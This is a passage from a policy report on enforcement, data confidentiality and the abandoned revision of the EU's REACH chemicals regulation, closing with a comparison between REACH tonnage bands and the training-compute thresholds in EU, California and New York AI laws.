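Importers had registered almost the same share in both groups, so the difference comes from the foreign suppliers' representatives. One possible reason is that a foreign paint maker, for example, may buy its ingredients from a dozen companies, and its representative would have to register each ingredient that reaches a tonne a year. ECHA blames a lack of knowledge, in one place among companies in the exporting countries and in another among EU importers, who may also be unwilling to comply. It offers no evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

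The failures are more basic than the data gaps ECHA finds in compliance checks. Inspectors checked whether a registration covered the import, so a substance could pass even if its dossier was full of weak waivers.

Customs data helped because registration depends on yearly tonnage, which is rarely clear from a single shipment. In 80% of the registration checks, the chemicals authority asked customs for import records and then investigated the company. It could add up the company's shipments of a substance over the previous year and look for a matching registration. About 14% of these checks found a breach, the same rate as in the 63 checks that customs and chemicals inspectors made together. Another 87 checks, on shipments that customs picked using risk profiles from the chemicals authority, found no breaches.

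A customs code for cleaning products does not show which substances a product contains, and the company named on the customs declaration may not be the importer under REACH. ECHA asked the Commission for more detailed codes for mixtures.

Authorities can keep a product off the market at the border much faster than they can act against a company with a deficient dossier. Customs can suspend a shipment but must release it unless the enforcement authority asks for a longer hold within four working days. Of the non-compliant goods that REF-12 inspectors caught before release, 88% never entered the EU and 8% entered after corrections. But these were mostly articles that breached restrictions, including 108 cases of jewellery. Most registration checks took place after customs had released the goods.

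The EU Chemicals Platform's summary, *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026), reports that one in three substances in mixtures lacked a registration, but notes that the checks were targeted. Hedlund's summary, *EU gemensamt projekt om Reach och import (REF-12)* (2026), gives the same rates as ECHA and adds that Swedish authorities stopped more than 40,000 products at the border in 2024.

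ECHA warns that it did not design the project as a market study and that the results may not be representative. Each country chose its own targets, and the number of checks ranged from 9 in Estonia to 428 in Belgium. The 32% therefore does not mean that a third of substances in all imported mixtures are unregistered. A 2020 project found registrations missing for 6.5% of substances, but it also covered EU manufacturers, so the two results do not show a trend.

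The same caution applies to the rates by country. Inspectors found failures in 48% of the substances they checked from Türkiye, 28% from Britain, 16% from China and 7% from the United States. ECHA suggests that Britain's high rate may result from the registrations lost through Brexit.

REF-12 did not cover Article 7, so it cannot show how many importers of articles fail to register or notify. Inspectors checked 1,168 articles against restrictions and found that 17% broke at least one. In checks for asbestos, which the EU has fully banned since 2005, 7 of 28 radio-controlled model cars failed.

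### Do importers of finished goods have an advantage?

EU producers complain that they pay for data while importers of finished goods do not, and the law does treat them differently. A dye works in Portugal uses registered dyes, whose price includes part of the cost of registration. A dye works in Bangladesh can color shirts with an unregistered dye and sell them in Portugal. EU manufacturers must also register a substance that they make only for export, while their foreign competitors in those markets have no such duty.

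Kokott argued similarly in the 2015 case that if importers of whole products had lighter duties than companies that make or import components, component suppliers would pass on their costs and assembling the product in the EU would become less attractive. Kokott also cited earlier case law under which importers should face the same obligations as EU manufacturers, or similar ones that bring their costs closer together. The argument about incentives is sound, but Kokott gave no figures for the costs or for any production that had moved abroad.

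For many goods, the direct cost is probably too small to matter. Suppose registering the dye in the earlier example costs €300,000, which the manufacturer recovers by selling 20 tonnes a year for 12 years. That adds €1.25 to the price of a kilogram of dye and a quarter of a cent to the cost of a shirt. Wage differences would matter far more to a clothing company. The burden is heavier for a specialised dye that sells 2 tonnes a year, and for products in which chemicals make up most of the cost.

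Losing access to a substance can matter more than the cost of registration. If no supplier registers a dye because sales are too low, EU dye works cannot buy it in quantities of a tonne or more, while foreign competitors can keep using it in shirts for the European market. Authorisation has the same effect because it controls the use of a substance only inside the EU. The EU can remove foreign competitors' advantage with a restriction that also covers imported articles, but the authorities have to prove the risk.

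## Confidential and published registration data

Anyone can look up a registered chemical on ECHA's website for free and read the results of its safety studies. The full laboratory reports generally stay with the companies that own them, so outsiders must rely on the registrants' summaries. ECHA has checked fewer than a quarter of registrations for compliance with REACH. University researchers and environmental groups could examine some of the rest, but only as far as the published data allow.

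### Three classes of information

Articles 118 and 119 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* set different rules for different parts of a dossier.

| Always published | Published unless ECHA accepts a reason for secrecy | Normally presumed harmful to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and labelling | Summaries of studies | Exact tonnage |
| Result of each toxicity study | Total tonnage band for the substance | Precise use |
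| Physical and chemical data, and behaviour in the environment | Trade names | Full composition of a mixture |
| No-effect levels for people and the environment | Purity and dangerous impurities, where the classification depends on them | Links between a supplier and its customers |
| Guidance on safe use | Other information from the safety data sheet | |

The chemical names of most hazardous substances are public too. A company can ask ECHA to withhold the name of a new substance for six years, or the name of one used only as an intermediate or in research.

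Suppose a firm makes 340 tonnes a year of a solvent for cleaning circuit boards. The public can see that the solvent irritates the eyes and at what dose it harmed rats. The public can also see the total tonnage band, unless the firm persuades ECHA to withhold it. A sole registrant has good reason to try, because the total band is its own. ECHA withholds the exact tonnage and the names of the firm's customers even if the firm doesn't ask.

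ECHA may still disclose information in the last column in an emergency. Anyone can also request it under the EU's general law on access to documents, and ECHA then has to weigh the company's commercial interests against any overriding public interest in disclosure.

### How a company claims confidentiality

The company makes its confidentiality claim in the registration dossier, where Article 10 requires it to identify the information and explain why publication could harm its own or someone else's commercial interests. Under a separate EU fee regulation, ECHA charges for each item, counting every study summary as one item, and charges smaller firms less. ECHA then decides whether the explanation is valid, and the company can seek a review if ECHA rejects it.

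Outsiders can see that ECHA has accepted a confidentiality claim but have little basis for judging whether it should have. *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH* (Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues, 2016) recommended that ECHA publish the company's reasons for each claim and ECHA's decision on it.

### Results, summaries and full reports

The law always makes the "result" of a study public but lets companies claim confidentiality for the summary. It does not define "result", but ECHA inferred that the term excludes the study's objectives, methods and conclusions. The law defines an ordinary study summary as one with enough information to judge whether the study is relevant, while a "robust" summary should be detailed enough for an independent assessment.

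For a 90-day rat study, the published result might be that 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had no effect and 250 damaged the liver. If ECHA has accepted a confidentiality claim for the study summary, readers may not learn how many rats the laboratory used or which organs it examined. They then cannot tell whether the study could have detected kidney damage, for instance.

The European Ombudsman (2013), who investigates complaints about EU bodies, examined a dispute over this boundary. In May 2010 someone asked ECHA for a company's dossier during a consultation on avoiding animal tests. The company objected that competitors would take advantage of its work, and that early publication would penalise it for registering before the deadline. ECHA released only the information it considered always public. The company complained that this still included study summaries, but the Ombudsman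 found no maladministration.

Even a robust summary is the registrant's own account of the study. ECHA often doesn't hold the full report, and the right of access covers only documents that an EU body has, so a citizen who asks ECHA for a report it doesn't hold will get nothing, however strong the public interest. (Readers of a redacted AI safety report similarly depend on the developer's account.) By contrast, *General Court orders disclosure of glyphosate-related scientific studies* describes a pesticide case in which the court ordered the release of studies on the weedkiller glyphosate that the EU's food safety authority held.

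### What researchers could check

Ingre-Khans and colleagues tested how far an outsider could follow a company's reasoning. They extracted everything that ECHA's website showed in September 2015 on the repeated-dose toxicity of 60 substances. They picked 51 at random from three groups with different amounts of data, and added nine well-studied substances that were subject to authorisation or restriction.

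The dossiers cited sources for these studies 523 times. In 328 cases (63%), the researchers could not identify the source because the author, title or publication details were missing. Most of these sources were companies' own reports. Excluding DEHP, a heavily studied plasticiser, the researchers could not identify the source for 118 of 147 key study summaries (80%).

Waivers were harder still to assess. Companies had omitted data 62 times, for 37 of the substances. The website gave a broad category for each omission, most often "other justification", but gave the specific reason for only two. ECHA's software withheld the field for the reason in every dossier, whether or not the company had asked for confidentiality, because the field might contain confidential information. An outsider could therefore see that a company had skipped a study but not whether it had a valid reason.

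The researchers also tried to trace how companies derived their safe exposure levels. A toxicologist usually starts from a dose in an animal study and divides it by an assessment factor, which allows for differences between rats and people and for other uncertainties. If a company publishes a level of 2 milligrams per cubic metre and a factor of 25, a reader can work out that it started from 50 and look for a study with that result. But two studies may have the same result, and companies often left out part of the calculation. Of 297 published levels, 74% came with an overall factor, 24% with an explanation of the separate factors behind it, and 22% with the starting value.

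Much of the missing reasoning was in the chemical safety reports, which ECHA releases only on request. In September 2014 the researchers asked for the reports on nine substances, but they withdrew the request after ECHA said it could not meet the legal time limit. They then asked for reports on five substances. ECHA found 28, averaging 100 pages each, and the researchers agreed to take only the lead registrants' versions. They received the five reports after 57 working days. ECHA had blacked out the names of unpublished studies' authors in all five, and the discussion of some results in one. At that pace, researchers could not examine thousands of substances through requests.

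The study covered one endpoint and did not test whether the companies' conclusions were correct. It also describes the website as it was in 2015, and ECHA has rebuilt it since.

*Toxicity studies used in registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH)* (Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues, 2019) tested accuracy by comparing 20 published studies with registrants' summaries of them. Some differences were typing errors, but some summaries left out parts of the study design, results or interpretation, and a few of these omissions could have mattered for the risk assessment. Twenty studies are too few to give an error rate for the register. The comparison also could not cover unpublished company reports, because outsiders cannot read them. Summaries of those reports may be better or worse, and only someone with access to the reports could check.

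Registrants also grade the reliability of the studies they submit. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* collected these grades from the public database in December 2014. Of the studies graded either reliable or unreliable, registrants rated 91% reliable, with or without restrictions. The studies may have been that good, but registrants also have an interest in grading them generously. In a second 2019 paper, *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data*, Ingre-Khans and colleagues found that registrants' evaluations were neither systematic nor transparent.

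The database still lets people outside the industry compare the hazards of nearly 10,000 substances from one source, which was impossible before REACH. *Chemical alternatives assessment of different flame retardants*, a study that used the dossiers to look for safer products, calls them a comprehensive source of hazard data. But it notes that registrants choose which data to include, and that the identity of a tested substance may be secret. The secrecy matters most when two studies disagree, because the laboratories may have tested different materials.

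### The arguments for secrecy and disclosure

Companies' main argument for secrecy is that studies are expensive and competitors should not get them for free. ECHA answered part of this argument in the Ombudsman case when it pointed out that a competitor cannot register by copying a published summary, because it still needs rights to the full report. The argument is even weaker for studies past the 12-year limit, which other registrants can already use for free.

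Full reports are more sensitive, since a competitor might use one to register outside the EU. The industry association Cefic wants the EU to publish robust summaries rather than full reports, so that the public gets the essential safety information and the owner keeps its investment. That is a reasonable compromise if the summaries are accurate, but outsiders need at least some full reports to check that.

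Trade secrets are a separate concern. The exact composition of a mixture may be a company's most valuable asset, and its tonnage can reveal the company's market share. A company's reason for omitting a rat study seems much less useful to competitors, unless the explanation describes its production process.

The case for disclosure rests on the registrant's conflict of interest. According to a policy brief from Stockholm University, companies both produce and evaluate the data on their own chemicals. An outside toxicologist who found a bad waiver could report it to ECHA, which might then check a dossier it would otherwise have skipped. Outsiders also make mistakes and may have their own agendas, but ECHA can verify their reports before acting.

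### What the EU courts decided

In December 2010 the environmental group ChemSec asked ECHA for the names of the companies that had registered 356 substances, most of them linked to cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. It also asked for the exact tonnages, or failing that the tonnage bands. ECHA refused to release the names and exact tonnages, and ChemSec and ClientEarth took it to court.

In *ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2015), the General Court upheld the agency's refusal to disclose exact tonnages. Because the law presumes that disclosing them harms companies, ECHA did not have to show harm for each substance. The groups could have overcome the presumption with specific evidence of a pressing public interest, but the court found that they had made only a general case for transparency and had not explained why the tonnage bands would not be enough.

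One answer would have been that only exact figures can reveal companies holding their output just below a threshold, which outsiders still cannot check.

The groups also relied on a rule that gives the public a stronger right to information about emissions into the environment. The court replied that making or selling a chemical does not in itself release it, and that a risk of release is not an emission. The higher Court of Justice took a broader view in a pesticide case in November 2016, holding that emissions include foreseeable releases in normal use. Cefic called that ruling a "dangerous precedent", according to CHEManager's *CEFIC Sees “Dangerous Precedent” in ECJ Ruling* (2016). The ruling may help people who ask for data on chemicals that users release directly, such as spray solvents, but probably not those who ask about chemicals that stay inside sealed equipment.

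Companies' names have less protection. *AQ v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (General Court, 2025) concerned a maker of two pesticide ingredients that companies may export from the EU but not sell there. The Swiss organisation Public Eye asked for documents on the exports, and the company objected to the release of its name and address because it feared a public outcry. The court ruled against the company, holding that REACH's presumption of harm does not cover a name on its own and that ECHA may not refuse a request because of what the requester might do with the information. The company's own website already listed both products, which weakened its case.

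### What has opened up

ECHA redesigned its public database in June 2016 and began to publish the summaries that connect a no-effect level to the study behind it, at first only for new and updated dossiers. In January 2024 it launched a replacement called ECHA CHEM, starting with the registration data. The new database is easier to search, but the legal limits on what ECHA may publish have not changed.

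The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) goes further by creating a common data platform, run by ECHA, for chemical data from the European Commission and five EU agencies. Public authorities will have full access, including to confidential data, while everyone else will see only what the original laws make public. The platform will withhold some information that may be harmless because nobody has assessed whether it is confidential. The public can still request it document by document.

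The platform will also include a database of study notifications. Outsiders cannot tell from summaries whether a company has reported all the relevant studies it owns, and the database could address this problem. If authorities know that a laboratory began a 90-day study, they can ask why it never appeared in the dossier. Cefic has objected to the administrative burden of notifying studies.

### Whose dossiers are deficient?

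The public can sometimes find out which substances have deficient dossiers, but rarely which companies are responsible. ECHA publishes versions of its evaluation decisions that identify the substance and the missing studies, usually with the registrants' names blacked out. It also publishes the names of a substance's registrants unless they have claimed confidentiality. Fieldfisher's *European Court of Justice rules on access to documents* dates this publication of names to 2011 and 2012.

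Combining a study order with the list of registrants can mislead readers about who owes the study. Suppose ECHA orders a prenatal toxicity study on a solvent with 12 registrants. Only three of them make or import at least 100 tonnes a year and so owe the study, but ECHA has to publish only the total tonnage band for the substance. A journalist who reported that all 12 owed the study would be wrong about nine of them.

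Appeals are more informative, because the published rulings name the company and describe the gap in detail. That is how the public knows about Celanese, Polynt and Esso. But a company that accepts ECHA's decision, or ignores it, does not appear in these rulings. There is no official finding to publish for registrations that ECHA has never checked.

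## Proposals to make registrations expire or be revoked

A REACH registration has no end date. A company that registered a solvent in 2010 can still sell it under that registration, even if nobody has opened the dossier since. If ECHA demands missing data and the company ignores it, ECHA cannot cancel the registration. In 2025 the European Commission drafted a revision of REACH that would have changed both rules, but it dropped the plan in April 2026.

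### The duty to update

Article 22 of REACH requires a company to update its registration "without undue delay" when it has relevant new information, such as a new use or new knowledge of a risk. Even old information counts as new if the company should reasonably have learned of it since its last update. REACH originally did not define "undue delay". According to the Food Packaging Forum's *Mandatory updating of REACH dossiers*, the Member States unanimously approved deadlines in July 2020, and the industry association Cefic welcomed them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) made the deadlines binding from December 2020.

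| What has changed | Latest date for the update |
|---|---|
| The company's identity, or the composition of the substance | 3 months after the change |
| The company has stopped making or importing the substance | 3 months after it stopped |
| The company has reached a higher tonnage band | 3 months after reaching it or, if the company needs new Annex VII or VIII tests, 3 months after it has the final test reports |
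| The company knows of a new risk, or should know | 6 months |
| The company sees a need for an Annex IX or X study | 6 months to file a testing proposal, or 12 if it covers a group of substances |
| The safety report or the guidance on safe use needs changing | 12 months |
| The EU has changed the data requirements in an annex | The day the change applies, unless the EU sets another date |

The dye firm in Turin that grows from 8 tonnes a year to 12 must therefore open negotiations with a laboratory within three months of reaching 10 tonnes, then update its dossier within three months of receiving the final reports. The regulation sets no limit on how long the laboratory may take.

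Most of these deadlines start with an event inside the company, so an inspector may struggle to prove when a firm learned of a risk. They also do little about gaps that existed from the start. If a firm believes it has a valid waiver for the 90-day rat study, it sees no need for the study, so the six-month deadline never starts.

### How often companies update

Cornu (2019), an ECHA official, reported in the presentation *Registration-dossiers* that companies had never updated 45% of the dossiers that were more than four years old. The figure for all dossiers was 67%, but this exaggerates the neglect because more than a third had come in for the 2018 deadline and many were less than a year old. Lead registrants did somewhat better and had updated over half of theirs. But most updates followed a request or a letter campaign from ECHA.

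*No data, no market?* (Romano, 2019), a presentation for the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, quotes similar findings from the Commission's review of REACH. Only 25% of dossier owners routinely reviewed their data, and ECHA had requested half of the updates. *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* (Hammon) summarises a study that ECHA commissioned to find out why companies were not updating their dossiers. Some did not know they had a duty to update, some were unsure who was responsible for it, and many lacked the resources.

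Companies also have a reason not to update old dossiers. When a company changes one section, ECHA checks the whole dossier for completeness, so the owner of a dossier from 2010 can avoid the stricter check introduced in 2016 by never updating it. In the study for ECHA, some registrants complained that even a minor change could take a lot of effort.

The 2020 deadlines do not seem to have changed these habits much. ECHA received about 9,000 updates a year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than before and enough to cover at most one in ten of the more than 90,000 registrations each year. *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* (Kostić and Koekkoek, 2025), written for the Dutch parliament, overstates the problem when it says that updating "almost never happens". APA Engineering reports that ECHA and national authorities now look for missed updates, starting with substances that need authorisation. Its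 example is a company that did not tell ECHA it had stopped making such a substance, an omission that is easier to spot than an undisclosed risk.

### What the 2025 draft would have changed

The Commission presented its plans to national authorities and interest groups on 3 April 2025. *EU REACH Revision*, a summary by the consultancy H2 Compliance, lists the main changes to registration, including a ten-year limit and fuller data for small volumes. CIRS's *Chemical Industry Voices "Overregulation" Concerns Over Final Proposal for EU REACH Regulation* describes these two changes in the same way.

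| Proposal | Rule today | Step it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations expire after ten years | No end date | Registration |
| ECHA can repeat the completeness check at any time | ECHA normally checks a dossier when a company submits or updates it | Completeness check |
| ECHA can revoke a registration if the company does not update it after an evaluation decision | ECHA refers the case to the Member State | Follow-up to compliance checks |
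| Companies that filed only physical and chemical data at 1 to 10 tonnes must supply all of Annex VII | Annex III lets many existing substances skip the toxicity tests | Data requirements |
| Companies must update the dossier when the EU identifies a substance as being of very high concern | No separate duty | Updating |
| Companies notify all polymers above one tonne a year, and register those that meet hazard criteria, in groups | Polymers are exempt | Scope of registration |
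| Newcomers can obtain studies on structurally similar substances | Owners generally have to share only data on the same substance | Data sharing |

Under the proposals, a company could have lost its registration by letting it expire, failing a repeated completeness check, missing the deadline for the fuller Annex VII data, or ignoring an evaluation decision.

The power to revoke a registration after an evaluation decision would have mattered most where ECHA had already found gaps in the data. Under the current rules, the company in Lyon that used a weak read-across instead of two animal studies can ignore ECHA's final decision and keep its registration number while the French authorities consider a penalty. Under the draft, ECHA could have revoked the registration, which would have barred the company from selling the solvent anywhere in the EU.

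Expiry would have removed inactive companies from the register after ten years, so a company that wanted to stay would have had to review its file. At present, an inactive company stays on the register, and ECHA has to find and pursue any fault in its file.

ECHA told Kostić and Koekkoek that it wanted more tools of this kind and saw little use in simply doing more compliance checks. The checks take a lot of staff time, a company needs two to five years to build a new dossier, and ECHA said that non-compliant companies face no consequences. National authorities can in fact impose penalties, but the remark suggests that ECHA relies little on them. The EEB made a more radical proposal to merge the completeness check with the compliance check, so that no substance could enter the market before someone had assessed its data. ECHA replied that the two checks are fundamentally different and cannot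 be combined.

### The arguments over expiry and revocation

The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH revision plans under criticism* cites a headline in which companies call the ten-year limit a "bureaucratic monster". CEPE, which represents makers of paint and printing ink, was milder and asked that the limit not add to costs and paperwork. It pointed out that paying for access to other companies' data is already a barrier for small firms. It also argued that ECHA's evaluation ensures that dossiers are complete and of good quality, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what ECHA finds when it checks them.

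The cost of renewal would depend on the state of the dossier. A company with a sound dossier would mainly spend staff time. A company with gaps might have to pay for new animal studies, but it already owed those studies, so expiry would only make it pay for them sooner. The concern about certainty is stronger. A paint maker that depends on one supplier's pigment could lose it because the supplier missed a date or decided that a low-volume product was not worth renewing. Many companies seem to have dropped products before the 2018 deadline because registering them was not worthwhile.

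Environmental groups saw revocation as a way to make "no data, no market" enforceable. ClientEarth's *Directions for the REACH revision* (2025) supports the new registration tools but criticises other parts of the plan. In a 2019 presentation, Romano had already asked authorities to restrict market access for companies that do not comply with ECHA's decisions. The presentation cites a Commission study that found administrative fines under REACH ranging from €1,000 to €2.5 million, and no penalty in Romania or Italy for breaching Article 5. A revocation by ECHA would have had the same effect in every country.

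The EEB's *Too little, too late* disputes that REACH is a heavy burden and says that it accounts for less than 3% of regulatory costs, according to Cefic's own data. That figure covers the current law, so it does not show what renewals would cost.

Manufacturers told the Dutch rapporteurs that deliberate non-compliance is rarer than critics suggest. They may be right, but ECHA would not have to prove bad intent to revoke a registration after an evaluation decision. By then the company has had a chance to comment, a right to appeal and time to comply, usually a year or more.

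### Would expiry create a new backlog?

A rough calculation suggests that making registrations expire every ten years would overload ECHA only if renewal included a scientific review. The workload is an obvious concern because ECHA would have to process every registration again each decade, and it has checked fewer than a quarter of them so far.

A ten-year limit on the more than 90,000 registrations would produce about 9,000 renewals a year if the dates were spread evenly. With the 9,000 ordinary updates, ECHA would receive about 18,000 submissions a year, somewhat more than the 15,558 it processed in 2017. In early 2019 the software was flagging about 21% of submissions for staff to read, according to Cornu. At that rate staff would read about 3,800 a year, fewer than the 4,752 they read in 2017. Staff would probably need to read a larger share of the old dossiers, but the completeness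 check could still handle the volume.

The expiry dates would cluster, though. If the ten years ran from the original registration, everything filed for the 2010 and 2013 deadlines would already have expired, and most of the 32,515 registrations that the Food Packaging Forum counted for the 2018 deadline would expire by 2028. If the rule took effect in 2028, about 62,000 registrations could fall due at once, less those of companies that have since left the market. The EU would have to stagger the renewals over several years, as it did the original deadlines.

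A compliance check at each renewal would be unmanageable. Companies have registered about 21,600 substances, so about 2,160 would come up for renewal each year under a ten-year cycle. ECHA checked 196 substances in 2025, and at that pace the backlog would grow by nearly 2,000 a year. If one employee can complete five checks a year, ECHA would need about 430 people to check every renewal.

Renewal with only a completeness check would be affordable, but would fix only some of the faults. Cornu analysed 50 decisions in which ECHA had rejected a read-across. In 48, the identity of a substance was unclear, and in 43 the company lacked evidence for its assumptions. ECHA staff already look at substance identity during the completeness check, so renewal might force companies to resolve many of the 48 cases of unclear identity. Registrations that lacked evidence would generally pass again, because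 the check does not cover the quality of the science.

ECHA could combine the two by checking every renewal for completeness and a random tenth of the substances for compliance. That would be 216 substances a year, slightly more than it checked in 2025. It would give the public an unbiased deficiency rate, which ECHA has never produced. But ECHA would have little time left for the substances it most suspects of being dangerous.

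The backlog objection hardly applies to the other proposals. Revoking registrations when companies ignore an evaluation decision would affect perhaps 70 substances a year, judging by the number ECHA recently referred to Member States. If ECHA had had the power to repeat completeness checks, it could have started with the dossiers from 2010 and 2013 and worked through them at its own pace. Together these two powers would probably have achieved most of what expiry could, at less cost to companies whose dossiers were sound.

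### How the revision failed

The Commission announced the revision in its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability in October 2020. In March 2023 it told national authorities that it would publish a proposal by the end of the year, including a way to revoke registrations (European Commission, 2023), but it missed that deadline. Agence Europe's *Revising REACH, banning PFAS* reports that in October 2024 most environment ministers called for an urgent review that would streamline the law as well as protect health.

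The Commission had a first version by September 2025, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the internal body that reviews the analysis behind new laws, rejected it on 26 September. Accounts of the reasons differ. IFRA's *REACH revision* (2025), a notice from the fragrance industry's association, cites unnamed sources who said the board found the justification and the analysis of competitiveness insufficient. Loureiro's *REACH Revision 2025* (2025) reports that policy experts blamed a mismatch with the Commission's new political priorities. The board had approved an earlier assessment in 2022, before those priorities changed. CIRS's *EU REACH 2.0 Faces Further Delay Due to Negative Opinion* lists unresolved health risks, slow procedures and weak enforcement. Those are the problems the revision aimed to solve, so CIRS may have mistaken the Commission's description of them for the board's criticism.

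Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* reports that Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told ministers on 21 October that there was no timeline. Several governments were still complaining about the delay in December, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a note on a separate law about ECHA's governance and budget.

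On 27 April 2026 Roswall told the European Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not publish the proposal. The Commissioner explained that companies needed legal certainty and predictability, which reopening REACH would not provide. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) also points to growing pressure from political parties and Member States, notably Germany. Cefic and its German counterpart supported the decision. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, and 14 with civil society. The count does not show whose arguments persuaded the Commission.

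Loureiro reports that some environmental advocates welcomed the earlier delay to the revision because they feared that legislators who wanted simpler rules would weaken the law once it was open to amendment.

### What the annexes can and cannot change

The Commission said it would instead simplify and modernise REACH through "comitology", in which the Commission drafts a technical change and a committee of national representatives votes on it, so Parliament and the Council do not negotiate a new law. Article 131 allows the Commission to use this procedure to amend the annexes, which contain the data requirements.

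The National Law Review expects that the Commission could still propose requiring more data for the low tonnage bands, but will not propose polymer registration or changes to the registration procedure. That would rule out ten-year validity and new revocation powers, because the articles of the regulation set how long a registration lasts and when ECHA may withdraw it.

An annex amendment could still achieve part of what expiry would. When the EU changes a data requirement, every company it affects has to update its registration by the day the change applies. If the Commission added a test for hormone disruption at 100 tonnes a year and above, thousands of companies would have to update their dossiers, and ECHA would check each updated dossier in full under the post-2016 rules. But a company that ignored the change would keep its registration number, and a national authority would have to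 act against it.

The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper for environment ministers dated 12 June, suggests three uses of comitology: updating the data requirements to match new EU hazard classes, standardising and digitalising safety data sheets, and making the rules simpler to apply. It also raises the question of how to close the "compliance gap", especially for imports, and leaves open whether that needs legislation. According to Agence Europe's *European Ministers agree not to reopen REACH*, the ministers agreed on 25 June not to reopen REACH for now. A summary by the Council of the EU (2026) says they concentrated on enforcement against imported substances and online sales. They paid less attention to deficient dossiers from companies inside the EU, which expiry and revocation would have addressed.

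The Commission can use the annexes to reduce data requirements as well as to add them. The EEB's *Debunking CEFIC's “Simplification” Agenda* (2026) responds to a leaked list of changes that Cefic wants made without new legislation. According to the EEB, Cefic proposes to give weight-of-evidence arguments a decisive role and let companies skip the 90-day and prenatal studies more often. Cefic's stated aim is to concentrate on data that add real value to a safety assessment, which is fair where toxicologists would learn nothing new from a study. But the EEB points out that ECHA's 2026 review lists poorly justified adaptations among the main reasons dossiers fail, so wider use of them would increase the need for checks while ECHA has gained no new means of enforcing the results.

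By September 2026 it was still unclear which annex changes the Commission would pursue, according to Lorusso. One candidate is a mixture assessment factor, an extra safety margin for people's exposure to many chemicals at once. In August, the Commission's environment department drew attention to research supporting the idea. Companies would have to recalculate what counts as safe, but they would use the studies they have already filed.

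## Compute thresholds compared with tonnage bands

Under REACH, a chemical's tonnage determines how much evidence a company must provide about it. Several AI laws similarly use training compute to determine which developers must report on the dangers of their models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion word fragments would therefore use about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's main threshold but below those in California and New York.

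### What each threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk to the EU market as a whole, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOP helps to show which models count as general-purpose, a category with lighter duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers on 2 August 2026.

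California's SB 53 has a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's main threshold. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

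| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Duties above the compute line alone | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Short public report on the model, incident reports within 15 days | Short public report on the model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | None | Public safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement renewed every two years |

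The American laws cover few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number covered by SB 53 at about five to eight, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

New York's disclosure statement resembles a "no data, no market" rule in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. It is closer to a REACH pre-registration than to a dossier, because New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, along with anything else the responsible office asks for. Unlike a REACH registration, the statement expires.

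### Why lawmakers chose compute

Companies track both compute and tonnage for their own reasons. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator with those records can therefore check the developer's figure without testing the model. The developer also knows the figure early. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission as saying that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

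Compute is harder for outsiders to verify than tonnage, because often only the developer and its cloud provider have the records of a training run. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider outside verification when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

The more important difference is that tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, while training compute is closer to a measure of hazard. Tonnage doesn't indicate how toxic a chemical is. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so compute roughly predicts what a model could do if misused. It doesn't predict how many people will use the model or how well the developer will protect it.

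That makes compute the better trigger for hazard tests. Exposure also predicts the worst harms from AI less well than it predicts those from chemicals. A factory that leaks ten times as much solvent usually does more damage, but one stolen copy of a model could be enough for a serious cyberattack.

Compute is still only a predictor of risk. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that it can be a poor proxy, but defend its use in rules on registration and documentation. They argue that if a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer merely does some extra paperwork. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a government used the same threshold to restrict deployment. Their argument works well for harmless models that a threshold catches, but is weaker for dangerous models that it misses, because missing one could do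 far more harm than extra paperwork.

### Fewer steps

REACH has four tonnage bands, and the minimum for the top band is a thousand times the minimum for the bottom one. California and New York use a single compute threshold, so a large developer must produce the same kinds of documents for a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP as for one trained with 10²⁸.

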